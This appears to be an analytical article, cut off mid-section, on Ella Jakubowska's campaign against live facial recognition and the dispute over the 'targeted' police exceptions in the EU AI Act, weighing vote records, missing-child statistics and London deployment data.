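# Ella Jakubowska and the dispute over "targeted" facial recognition in the EU AI Act

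## What the two sides were fighting over

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. One of the longest disputes in that period was over a short provision on police use of facial recognition in streets, stations and other public places. Digital-rights groups wanted a ban without exceptions. Interior ministries, police bodies and much of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that is the largest in the European Parliament, wanted a ban with exceptions for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and catching serious offenders. The final law has exceptions. Supporters call the use they allow "targeted" because the law limits it to named purposes, persons, places and times. Opponents reply that it is not targeted, because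 the cameras check everyone in a crowd.

### Jakubowska, EDRi and the campaign

Ella Jakubowska argued for the full ban on behalf of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network that had 44 member organisations in 2020. She had studied human rights and worked in digital transformation at an engineering and technology company, according to her biography in about:intel's *The urgent need to #reclaimyourface* (2021). When EDRi published its first full case for the ban in May 2020, she was its policy and campaigns officer, according to ID Tech Wire. She later led its policy work on biometrics, and by June 2023 she was signing as senior policy adviser.

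That first statement came almost a year before there was a draft law. The Commission was consulting on a white paper on AI, and had reportedly considered and dropped a temporary ban on facial recognition. In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with facial recognition or similar technology in public spaces, and asked the EU and its member states to permanently stop any such processing that could lead to mass surveillance. Their demand covered schools, local councils and companies as well as the police, and included shopping centres and stadiums as well as streets.

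Both sides used the word "targeted", but they meant different things by it. In their paper, Jakubowska and Naranjo defined mass surveillance as any monitoring that is not "targeted" against a specific individual. They were willing to let the law permit "targeted identification checks" if these were proportionate and people had a remedy against abuse. For EDRi, a measure is targeted when the authorities already have reason to suspect the person they are watching. In the Commission's later draft, a search is targeted when police know whom they are looking for, however many other faces the camera has to check.

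EDRi and its allies took the demand to the public through a campaign called Reclaim Your Face. It included a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. By April 2021 the petition had just over 43,500 signatures, according to Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe. Two years later, in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Jakubowska put the whole campaign at eighty organisations and a quarter of a million supporters.

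Neither side was uniform. Most governments in the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws, wanted exceptions, but Jakubowska noted that Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the Council's position. Charities for missing children lobbied alongside the interior ministries. In the Parliament, the Socialists, Greens, Left and most liberals opposed the EPP on this point. So did at least one member of the far-right AfD, who told The European Conservative that supporters of live facial recognition were "Chinese CP-lite". The two sides argued mostly through papers, amendments and speeches.

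### How live facial recognition works

Biometric identification means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, gait or other bodily features with a database of many people. When this is done at a distance, typically without the person's active involvement, EU lawmakers call it remote biometric identification, or RBI. The standard example is a street camera used to look for known faces.

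Facial recognition software searches each frame from an ordinary video camera for anything shaped like a face, cuts it out and straightens it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place every time. A neural network then converts the picture into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs so that pictures of the same person yield more similar lists than pictures of different people.

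Before the operation, police have put photographs of the people they are looking for through the same network. The resulting set of templates is the watchlist. The system compares each passer-by with every entry on it and computes a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as vectors. For a passer-by's template *x* and a watchlist entry *w*, the score is

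s(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖),

which approaches 1 as the two templates line up. If the highest score reaches a threshold *t* that the operator has chosen, the system sends an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures side by side and decides whether to stop the person. If no score reaches the threshold, there is no alert, and a well-run system deletes the template at once. But it has to make the template first, and it does so for everyone whose face the camera catches. Neither side disputes this. They disagree about whether it matters.

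Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, alerts that wrongly identify a passer-by as someone on the watchlist, but raising it lets more of the people police are looking for pass unnoticed. Larger crowds and watchlists also produce more false matches, because each extra face or entry adds comparisons that can go wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system confuses one pair of strangers in ten million. Checking 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 entries would then involve 500 million comparisons and produce about 50 false matches, which could keep officers busy despite the tiny error rate per comparison.

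Unlocking a phone with a face uses much of the same technology for a different task, which engineers call verification. The phone compares one face with one stored template to check whether the person holding it is its owner. This does not require searching a database of other people, and the owner has chosen to take part. Jakubowska did not ask the EU to ban verification, and she welcomed the fact that the Parliament's text left it alone.

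The AI Act distinguishes two kinds of RBI by timing. In real-time, or live, RBI, the capture, comparison and result happen without significant delay, so an officer can act while the person is still nearby. In post, or retrospective, RBI, the authorities run the comparison later on recorded material, such as a week of stored footage after a robbery. The technical steps are nearly the same. EDRi held that post RBI can do just as much harm, while most lawmakers thought it easier to control because a judge has time to review the request. This disagreement led to the main bargain in the Parliament.

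### The Commission's draft and the Council's wider exceptions

The Commission's draft of April 2021 prohibited real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It did not prohibit private companies from using the same technology, leaving that to data protection law and to the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, and it did not prohibit post RBI by anyone. Even on its own ground the ban had three exceptions. Police could use live recognition where strictly necessary

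1. to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
3. to detect, locate, identify or prosecute the perpetrator or suspect of certain offences.

For the last of these, the draft required the offence to be among the 32 categories in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant, which range from terrorism and murder to fraud and trafficking in endangered plants. The offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned, a threshold that includes offences for which courts usually impose much shorter sentences. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, and a member state could use the exceptions only after writing them into national law.

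In the Council, governments began loosening this text within months. Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU*, drawing on a Statewatch analysis, described a compromise circulated by Slovenia, which chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2021. The compromise let other bodies run the systems on behalf of the police and added threats to critical infrastructure to the permitted purposes. Both changes survived into the Council's official position, which the member states' ambassadors settled in November 2022 and ministers adopted in December. That position also widened the range of crimes for which suspects could be sought. The EU-wide arrest-warrant list had capped the number of eligible crimes, but a government could now include others if its own law punished them with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

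### The Parliament's votes of May and June 2023

The Parliament, by contrast, wanted a stricter ban. Its internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteurs. The text they negotiated removed all of the Commission's exceptions for real-time RBI and extended the ban to everyone, not only the police. On 11 May 2023 the committees held a separate vote on the biometric ban because the EPP opposed it. The rapporteurs had feared a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported.

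The same text also banned retrospective identification (post RBI), but allowed police to use it in cases of serious crime if a court authorised them. EDRi was disappointed not to get a full ban. Jakubowska attributed the exception to the need for agreement across the political groups, and the EPP appeared to accept the package. In their final vote, the committees adopted the whole report by 83 to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 26 of the 29 EPP members who took part as voting in favour, among them Jeroen Lenaers and Geoffroy Didier, who a month later defended the exceptions before the full Parliament.

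In early June the EPP tabled amendments to bring the exceptions back. They largely restored the Commission's list, which covered missing people, terrorist attacks and suspects in serious crimes, and they required prior approval. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* reports that the move surprised the other groups, since the EPP had already obtained its concession on post RBI. Volpicelli (2023) reported in Politico that the group acted against the wishes of its own Christian Democrats in charge of the file. The EPP replied that the groups had left it free to propose changes, but other groups told The European Conservative that no such understanding existed.

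On 14 June, the full Parliament held nearly thirty recorded votes on parts of the Act, which HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists by amendment number. Newspapers and campaigners then published several different margins for what sounded like one decision. The official counts are in an annex to the minutes entitled "Results of votes", but the figures below come from the press, a member of the Parliament and a lobby group. Most of them are consistent when each is matched to the correct vote.

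| Vote on 14 June 2023 | For | Against | Gap | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on real-time RBI without exceptions | 335 | 235 | 100 | Euronews |
| EPP amendment 801, on missing children | 268 | 300 | 32 | The Irish Times, AMBER Alert Europe |
| EPP recital on the benefits of real-time RBI | 233 | 327 | 94 | Euronews |
| Extra ban on automated behavioural surveillance | 277 | 306 | 29 | Patrick Breyer |
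| The whole text | 499 | 28 | 471 | Euronews and others |

The first row comes from *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, a Euronews article by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. It probably records the separate vote on amendments 220 to 223, which removed the Commission's exceptions. The vote on the exception for missing children was much closer. The Irish Times reported 300 against and 268 in favour. AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that had lobbied for the exception, published the same count, and also reported 48 abstentions and identified the amendment. The amendment would have passed if 17 opponents had changed sides. The recital in the third row, an explanatory passage without binding force, would have stated that the benefits of real-time RBI can outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances. It received 35 fewer votes in favour than the exception for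 missing children.

EDRi's numbers match the reported counts less well. Jakubowska wrote that the majorities on the biometric parts ranged from 38 to 94. The 94 is clearly the margin on the recital, but none of the reported counts gives 38, and the 100-vote margin on the ban itself lies outside her range. For behavioural surveillance, Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) gives a margin of 29, where she has 27. Breyer is a Pirate Party member who had campaigned for an extra ban on it. Members may register corrections after a vote, which could explain such small differences, but for the closest vote on facial recognition, the count of 300 to 268 is better supported. Either way, her summary of the result as "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide" holds.

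So the Parliament entered the negotiations with a ban on real-time RBI for everybody and a narrow police exception for post RBI. The Council's position was further from that than the Commission's draft. Diplomats from four large member states told Volpicelli they would not accept a full ban. In a BBC interview reported by Biometric Update, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, defended using RBI in specific cases such as terrorism and missing children. The three institutions had to agree on one text in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles most EU laws. The first session began on the evening of the vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

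## The case for exceptions: missing children and terrorism

Supporters of the exceptions made their case most fully on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote, when the Parliament debated the Act in Strasbourg. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), has about a dozen members backing police use of live recognition in speeches or written statements, most of them from the EPP. Nobody laid out the whole argument in order, but the speeches fit together like this:

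1. In some emergencies, minutes decide whether someone lives.
2. Live facial recognition can save those minutes.
3. A court order, with limits on purpose, place and time, keeps the intrusion on everyone else small.
4. In a state under the rule of law, courts and parliaments can enforce those limits.

If all four are true, then under a total ban someone will sooner or later die whom a narrow exception would have saved. Supporters can make this argument even if they concede that police would use the exception only a few times a year.

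### The speeches of 13 June

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, said that "when a child goes missing, every second counts" and that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours. He wanted the Parliament to discuss how AI could protect citizens as well as how to protect citizens from AI. Two Swedish colleagues, Arba Kokalari and Sara Skyttedal, spoke of attacks and kidnappings in progress, and Skyttedal said the technology could save lives.

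Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked Andreas Schwab, another German member, about Russia, where police used facial recognition to drag people out of the metro and arrest them for political reasons. Schwab answered that total live surveillance must stay banned. He said his group wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and for terrorism, because many members thought those cases called for quicker action than the committees' text allowed. He also asked for respect for countries that had lived through a lot of terrorism.

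The EPP's amendments went beyond missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier, a French member, told the chamber that police could also use live recognition to catch people who had committed offences punishable by at least three years in prison. That is a much larger group than kidnappers and terrorists, and finding them is rarely as urgent.

The speakers wanted stricter safeguards than the Commission did. Pilar del Castillo Vera of Spain wanted judicial authorisation and a time limit in every case. Krzysztof Hetman of Poland said the most important condition was a decision by an independent court. Tom Vandenkendelaere of Belgium, in a written statement, also wanted limits on where the technology could be used. The Commission's draft let an independent authority give approval instead of a judge, and let police start without approval in urgent cases. Police cannot wait for a court if every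 second counts, but an order that comes later does not protect anyone at the moment of the search. Jakubowska's main objection is that the cameras also scan passers-by, and whether a court order would keep the intrusion small depends on how much weight one gives to them.

Javier Zarzalejos, also of Spain, complained that opponents brought up China to silence the debate whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern. He was talking about specific exceptions in European states under the rule of law. Alessandro Panza, an Italian from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, agreed that Western democracies had the safeguards to use the technology. Zarzalejos had a point, since we can infer little about what a Spanish judge would permit from what the Chinese police do. But Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, had raised a harder objection earlier in the debate, and none of the supporters responded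 to it. He had asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country in control of the cameras.

Didier made the argument most sharply, accusing the left-wing groups of putting ideology above security and telling them they would have to explain themselves to the public. Tony Porter, Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales until 2020, argued much the same after the vote. He told Jacques (2023), in *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*, that a ban in all circumstances would "protect known criminals" and "endanger innocent civilians". By then Porter was chief privacy officer at Corsight, which sells facial recognition.

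Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, supported the exceptions for a different reason. He wrote that nobody in Europe would develop a technology that could not be used there.

### What governments and police bodies asked for

In the Council, governments asked for much more than help with missing children. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors, obtained by the journalists' network Investigate Europe. On 18 November 2022 the French representative insisted that the Act's exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted that exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported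 this position.

Police who rely on an exception still need the court order and must respect the limits on purpose, place and time. The Act imposes none of these conditions on activities it excludes, though national constitutions and other laws still apply.

In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes for which police could use live recognition. Greece demanded that the ban exclude prisons and border zones. The journalists chose which passages to publish, and ministers may have discussed abducted children elsewhere in the same meetings. Still, the governments would use the exceptions themselves, and their requests are hard to reconcile with Schwab's assurance that there would be only two.

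Police bodies also lobbied. The European Clearing Board is a group of national police officials set up in 2020 to steer the Innovation Lab at Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, the board's Strategic Group on AI, led by France and the Netherlands in 2023, met at least 19 times between the Act's proposal and its adoption, with the Act on the agenda at all but one meeting. The March 2023 agenda highlighted the Parliament's plan to remove the exceptions for live recognition. An internal document from the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which Europol hosts, credited the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics. Statewatch could not verify that claim, and a body reporting on its own influence has reason to exaggerate it.

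The same documents include a 2021 survey that gives less support to the case for live recognition. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police and border databases, had asked national authorities which uses of AI they considered feasible. Twenty countries answered, mostly through interior ministries and police. They rated biometric recognition in investigations, which usually means post RBI, as more feasible, and unsupervised real-time recognition as less feasible. The exceptions would have kept an officer in charge of each alert, so the survey is not direct evidence against them. But it suggests that most police forces did not feel they lacked live recognition in 2021.

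### Three hours

AMBER Alert Europe relied on the same statistic as Lenaers. After the vote, it said that more than 250,000 children go missing in the EU every year, one every two minutes, and that 76% of abducted children found dead had died within three hours. It argued that AI could be used in these searches without violating fundamental rights, and it urged the Commission and the Council to maintain their positions.

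The 76% figure comes from research on murders that followed abductions in the United States, summarized in the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *2006 Child Abduction Murder Study* (2006). The first round of that research, *Case Management for Missing Children Homicide Investigation* (Hanfland, Keppel and Weis, 1997), put the share at 74%. It used 577 cases from 44 states, according to *Missing and Exploited Children's Program*, a publication of the US Justice Department's office for juvenile justice (OJJDP). The second round, *Investigative Case Management for Missing Children Homicides* (Brown, Keppel and colleagues, 2006), added 175 solved cases and put the total at more than 800 murders. The sample is large for such a rare crime, but it is at least twenty years old and contains no European cases.

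Every child in the sample was murdered. So the figure describes how quickly a killer acts, given that the child is going to die, and not how likely a missing child is to be killed. Lenaers and AMBER Alert Europe both worded it correctly. Next to the 250,000, though, it is easy to misread. Hanfland and colleagues estimated about 100 such murders a year in the United States, or roughly one for every 10,000 reports of a missing child. The chance that a given report concerns a child who will be dead within three hours of an abduction is then about

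0.76 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 13,000.

Nobody has shown that the American ratio holds in the EU. If it did, the 250,000 reports of missing children a year would include about 25 murders, 19 of them within three hours. A supporter could still reasonably say that the exception is meant for exactly those 19 children.

AMBER Alert Europe gave no breakdown of the rest of the 250,000 cases. European hotlines for missing children have long recorded runaways as their largest group, followed by children taken by a parent. Abductions by strangers make up around one per cent or less. The American researchers described a similar pattern, in which most missing children soon turn up by themselves and many of those who are taken are with an estranged parent or another relative. Some runaways are in serious danger, but few of the remaining cases depend on finding a child within three hours.

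The American studies give little reason to expect cameras to save children who must be found within hours. In nearly 60% of the murders, more than two hours passed between someone noticing that the child was missing and the call to the police. If the child is killed within three hours, that delay leaves police less than one hour. In that time they have to decide that the child is not simply late, get a usable photograph, obtain approval or invoke the urgent procedure, and put the face on a watchlist. The child then has to walk past a camera while facing it. Hanfland and colleagues found that in 80% of cases killer and victim first met within a quarter of a mile of the child's home, and they advised police to search the area and knock on doors.

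Permanent cameras on every street would shorten the delay, but they would be very different from a van that police send out on a judge's order. The faster the search has to be, the more of the system must be in place before anyone goes missing.

Live recognition has more to offer when police have hours or days. About a quarter of the murdered children were still alive after three hours, and 11.5% after a day. A parent taking a child abroad has a known face and a limited choice of stations and airports, as does the terrorist on the run after an attack in Vandenkendelaere's example. These are better arguments for the exception than the 76% figure, but they depend on the technology finding people.

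### Does live recognition find people?

Benifei, a rapporteur who opposed the technology, said in the debate that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy. He listed children among the people for whom the technology is inaccurate, which would make it less useful for finding missing children. Breyer, another opponent, said that biometric mass surveillance had not found a single terrorist or prevented a single attack, and that up to 99% of the people it flagged were innocent.

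The best-known European trial at the time was at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where Germany's federal police tested live recognition in 2017 and 2018 with about 300 commuters who had volunteered to play the wanted persons. The interior ministry reported that the systems recognised them more than 80% of the time and raised a false alarm for fewer than one passer-by in a thousand. The volunteers used the station regularly, so the trial measured whether the software could match a face, not whether police could find someone whose whereabouts they did not know.

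London now has much better evidence. Its police are outside the EU and do not need a judge's order for each deployment, but they use live recognition on a scale that no EU force has matched, and they publish the results. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs more than 250 deployments between January and 16 October, with watchlists that grew from about 17,000 faces to more than 18,000. The force also ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras on lampposts instead of vans. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the number of arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the number of faces. Two other British forces had more mixed results. Sussex police reported no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial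 recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Carter (2026) reported in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, ended a London trial without a single arrest.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 18 deployments, 1–16 October 2026 | about 260,000 | 190 | 2 | 93 | Metropolitan Police |
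| Notting Hill Carnival area, 30–31 August 2026 | about 293,000 | 221 | 1 | 129 | Metropolitan Police |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | not given | 1 | 173 | UKPOL, Biometric Update |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | not given | Biometric Update |
| British Transport Police trial | more than 500,000 | not given | 1 | 0 | Carter |

(The totals in the first two rows are sums of the log's daily entries.)

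These numbers refute Breyer's 99%, at least for London, where about one alert in a hundred was false in the first half of October. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces over a full year, none of which led to an arrest. However, the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the period covered by the force's 2025 report were Black. The force responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

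Later arrest figures also weaken Benifei's claim that there is no proven benefit, if arresting wanted people counts as a benefit. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, with people involved in violence against women and girls accounting for more than a quarter. The force has since reported more than 2,100 arrests from the start of 2024, including those of over 100 sex offenders.

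It is harder to tell how much safer this has made London. Police would have caught some of these people anyway. The force points to a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon pilot area compared with the year before, but without a similar area that had no cameras, it is impossible to know how much of that fall the cameras caused. Around two in five of the alerts in early October led to no action. The log also leaves out anyone on the watchlist who walked past without the system recognising them.

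The log lists five purposes for which the force may use live recognition, including policing "Missing Person Hotspots" and protecting critical national infrastructure, perhaps the closest of the five to counter-terrorism. No deployment in 2026 carries either label. Nearly all the entries are for crime hotspots, and the rest are for events such as the carnival and football matches. The log does not show who was on the watchlists, so they may have included a missing person. London's record is, however, evidence for the third item on the Commission's list, the search for suspects, which Schwab had left out when he described what his group wanted.

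The supporters who spoke in the debate did not name any child whom live recognition had found or any attack it had stopped, and neither did AMBER Alert Europe in its statement after the vote. Breyer's claim about terrorists is impossible to prove, but a single counterexample, which nobody offered, would have refuted it.

Police successes with "facial recognition" are often cases of post RBI, which searches recorded footage. A live system only looks for faces already on its watchlist, so it cannot identify an unknown attacker in a recording. At the end of the debate Vestager said that people need to know the police can do their job if the worst happens. Benifei replied that the committees' text already allowed police to act, using recorded material and with a judge's approval. His reply covers a suspect whom police have yet to identify, but not an abducted child, when it may not yet be certain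 that there has been a crime and tomorrow may be too late. Supporters of the exception were right to press that case.

Jakubowska complained that the authorities withhold the evidence for these systems on security grounds. London's log shows that a police force can publish a great deal without revealing its operations, although the force did not publish it in reply to her. Secrecy has some justification in terrorism cases, since an account of how police stopped a plot could help the next plotter. It is much harder to justify for missing children, because police routinely publish their names and photographs, and a force whose cameras had found one would have good reason to announce it.

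## Jakubowska's reply: a search for one person scans everyone

Jakubowska's main objection is that a live system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one. She also doubted that live recognition finds people, but her objection does not depend on that. In 2020, she and Naranjo wrote that inaccurate biometric mass surveillance is a problem, and that a system with 100% accuracy "can be even worse", because it would be better at singling out particular groups.

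### Three meanings of "targeted"

People who call a search targeted can mean that

- the police are looking for a particular person,
- they may look only in certain places and at certain times, or
- the system processes only the data of the person they are looking for.

Police can run a live search for one person by putting a single photograph on the watchlist. The final Act partly requires this kind of targeting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, police may use live RBI only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, with some leeway for terrorist threats. The Act also requires limits on place, duration and the categories of people affected. If police park a camera van outside one station for three hours, on a judge's order, to look for one girl, the search is targeted by person, place and time.

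But even with a better algorithm or a stricter judge, the system could not process only the girl's data, because it has to compare each face with her photograph to find hers. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) therefore describes the process as many-to-many matching, in which "every single person gets scanned" even if police are looking for only one.

Supporters can correctly call the search targeted even though, as opponents point out, the scanning is not. Defining "targeted" does not settle which of these facts should matter more. In EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), Jakubowska later called the Act's reference to a "targeted" search for victims ambiguous. She suggested that campaigners cite the Italian data protection authority, which had concluded that uses in public space can never be targeted. A court is unlikely to accept that reading,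 because the exception for victims would then permit nothing and lawmakers would have written it for no purpose.

### From passers-by to a full ban

Jakubowska did not number the steps of her argument, but the texts she signed in 2020 and 2023 contain these:

1. A live search for anyone scans everyone who passes.
2. Cameras, databases and processors must be in place before the search, and the authorities can then use them for other things.
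3. Some child is always missing and some threat is always present, so even narrow exceptions allow near-permanent use.
4. People who may be under observation behave differently, for example by staying away from protests.
5. Safeguards cannot cure any of this.
6. Therefore only a full ban will do.

Jakubowska raised the worry about permanence from the start. In *Digital Rights Group Asks EU to Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, Weiss (2020) quoted her as saying that biometric mass surveillance would make the suspicion of an emergency "a permanent feature of public life". She made the argument most fully in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, an opinion article from November 2023, when the Parliament was reportedly considering exceptions in the trilogue. She argued that nobody can allow "just a little bit" of biometric mass surveillance without opening the floodgates.

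### If the system deletes the scan at once

Supporters can reply that the scan hardly affects a passer-by, because a well-run system immediately deletes a template without a match and no officer ever looks at it. This is a good answer to one of the fears in the 2020 paper, which quoted the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment. The court worried about people who wonder whether unusual behaviour is "always kept on record", and immediate deletion would leave no record.

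But Jakubowska and Naranjo pointed out that even a brief analysis on a local device counts as processing under EU data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, also issued a joint opinion on the Commission's draft with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They insisted that police have legal obligations towards everyone they monitor in an open area, not only the suspects (EDPB and EDPS, 2021).

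Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view of number plates in December 2018. It held that automatic checks interfere with the rights of every driver they cover, even if the system immediately deletes non-matches, but that the law may still allow them if the purpose is important enough. That seems about right for faces too, although a face is more sensitive than a number plate. Police still have to justify the scan, though deletion makes that easier. Passers-by also have to trust that the system does delete their data and that nobody changes the setting later.

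### One child and 200,000 passengers

Suppose, hypothetically, that 200,000 people pass through a station every day and that police are looking for one missing child. There is a 1% chance that the child comes through on a given day, and a 90% chance that the system then recognises her. The expected number of true alerts per day is

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009,

or one in about 111 days of searching. If the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it also produces 20 false alerts a day, which comes to 20 / 0.009, or some 2,200, for every true one. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates. The middle row uses the rate that follows from the Metropolitan Police's report of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces.

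| False matches | False alerts a day | False alerts per true alert | Faces scanned a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 faces | 20 | about 2,200 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 250,000 faces (London) | 0.8 | about 89 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 faces | 0.2 | about 22 | 200,000 |

The ratio of 22 false alerts to every true one is high mainly because the child so rarely comes through. At that error rate, officers deal with one false alert every five days, and a second look at the photographs may be enough to dismiss it. A search for one child could produce even fewer false alerts, since it would compare each face only with that child's, while London's police compare each face with thousands. But police might lower the threshold to avoid missing the child, which would add some false alerts.

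The argument from errors is therefore weakest in the case that supporters care about most. It has also weakened since Jakubowska called public facial recognition "notoriously unreliable" in 2023. Her 2024 guide for EDRi put the accuracy of London's pilots at about 19%, but London's recent record is far better.

But the number of faces scanned is the same in every row. For each true alert, the cameras scan 200,000 / 0.009, or about 22 million, faces, many of them belonging to the same commuters on different days. A system that never missed the child and never raised a false alarm would still scan 20 million. At an industry workshop in 2021, Xabier Lareo, an official at the EDPS, warned more generally against judging these systems by their accuracy before asking whether they are necessary and proportionate, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*.

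### Cameras in place beforehand

Jakubowska warned of "vast networks of public cameras and sensors" that would stand ready "at the press of a button". Police can answer that they don't need a network because they can send a van, as they do in most of London's deployments. Jakubowska later drew on this difference in her guide for EDRi. She argued that the exception for threats might be read to exclude permanent systems, as opposed to temporary or mobile cameras, because a specific threat is limited in time and scope.

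But a van is likely to arrive too late in the most urgent abductions, so supporters who cite the importance of the first three hours are in effect asking for something close to the network Jakubowska feared.

Much of that network already exists. Jakubowska and Naranjo noted in 2020 that authorities can add biometric analysis to ordinary CCTV. Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi made a similar point about post RBI, which stored footage makes easier, in *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*. This weakens the claim that an exception would create the infrastructure. But it also makes the law more important, because a city that has the cameras needs only software, computing power and a watchlist to start scanning faces, and a legal ban may be the main remaining obstacle.

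### Some child is always missing

In June 2023 Jakubowska wrote for EDRi that even counter-terrorism and searches for missing children are "very broad" grounds. She added that, as the EDPS had pointed out, police routinely use such examples to justify near-permanent surveillance. The EDPS made a narrower claim in its joint opinion with the EDPB. They predicted that, despite the limits in the draft law, there would "almost always" be enough potential suspects to justify continuous use. This prediction was about suspects rather than missing children, and it didn't describe what police routinely did.

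The prediction looks sound when police are searching for suspects. London's police limit the place and time of each deployment, yet they carry out nearly one a day. The comparison is imperfect, because they do so without the court orders that the EU exceptions would require.

The argument is weaker for missing children. AMBER Alert Europe's figure of 250,000 reports a year is almost 700 a day, so some child is always missing. But an order to look for one child at one station this afternoon does not let police keep scanning tomorrow, and a judge should ask why they expect the child to be there. Use becomes near-permanent if courts approve one order after another without much thought, or if a single order covers a standing list. Jakubowska's 2024 guide for EDRi distinguished searching with one missing person's image from scanning passers-by against a whole database of missing people, and advised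 campaigners to challenge the use of such a database.

Whether exceptions also grow is a separate question that needs evidence. Jakubowska predicted that campaigners would soon be fighting such laws in all 27 member states. She cited Serbia, where the government's plans for Huawei cameras had led to two draft laws, both withdrawn according to the SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024). Jakubowska and Naranjo cited a closer precedent in telecommunications data, which states first collected to find terrorists and later used against burglars. Lareo also expected that systems set up to find missing children would come to be used for other purposes. This makes expansion plausible, but it doesn't show that a court-supervised exception must expand. Serbia's withdrawn drafts suggest that opponents can sometimes prevent it.

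### Do people behave differently?

Jakubowska wrote that research had proven that scanning everyone in public spaces has a "severe chilling effect on democracies", but her article does not name the research. The 2020 paper relies mainly on courts and official bodies. In the census judgment, the German court reasoned that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may decide not to go. The EU's Court of Justice wrote in 2014 that blanket retention of communications data was likely to make people feel constantly watched. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency thought that facial recognition could lead people to avoid important places or events. These are sensible predictions of how people would react, but not measurements of what they do. The paper also cites a finding that more than 80% of Europeans oppose sharing their facial image with the authorities, which is evidence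 of their attitudes but not of a change in behaviour.

The evidence is better for online surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. But that finding is far from an estimate of how many people would skip a demonstration because of a police van.

The people in this dispute disagree about how large the chilling effect is, but few deny that it exists. The Commission's own guidelines on the Act, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, warn that a feeling of constant surveillance may discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. An openly announced search for one girl at one station probably keeps nobody away from a protest, but a city full of cameras that may or may not be scanning could well keep people away. The effect depends as much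 on what people believe about the cameras as on how the cameras are used. A ban on live use would not be enough to remove the fear, because police could still search the recordings. The EDPB and EDPS thought that post RBI (remote biometric identification from recordings) at a political protest would also have a significant chilling effect.

### Can safeguards be enough?

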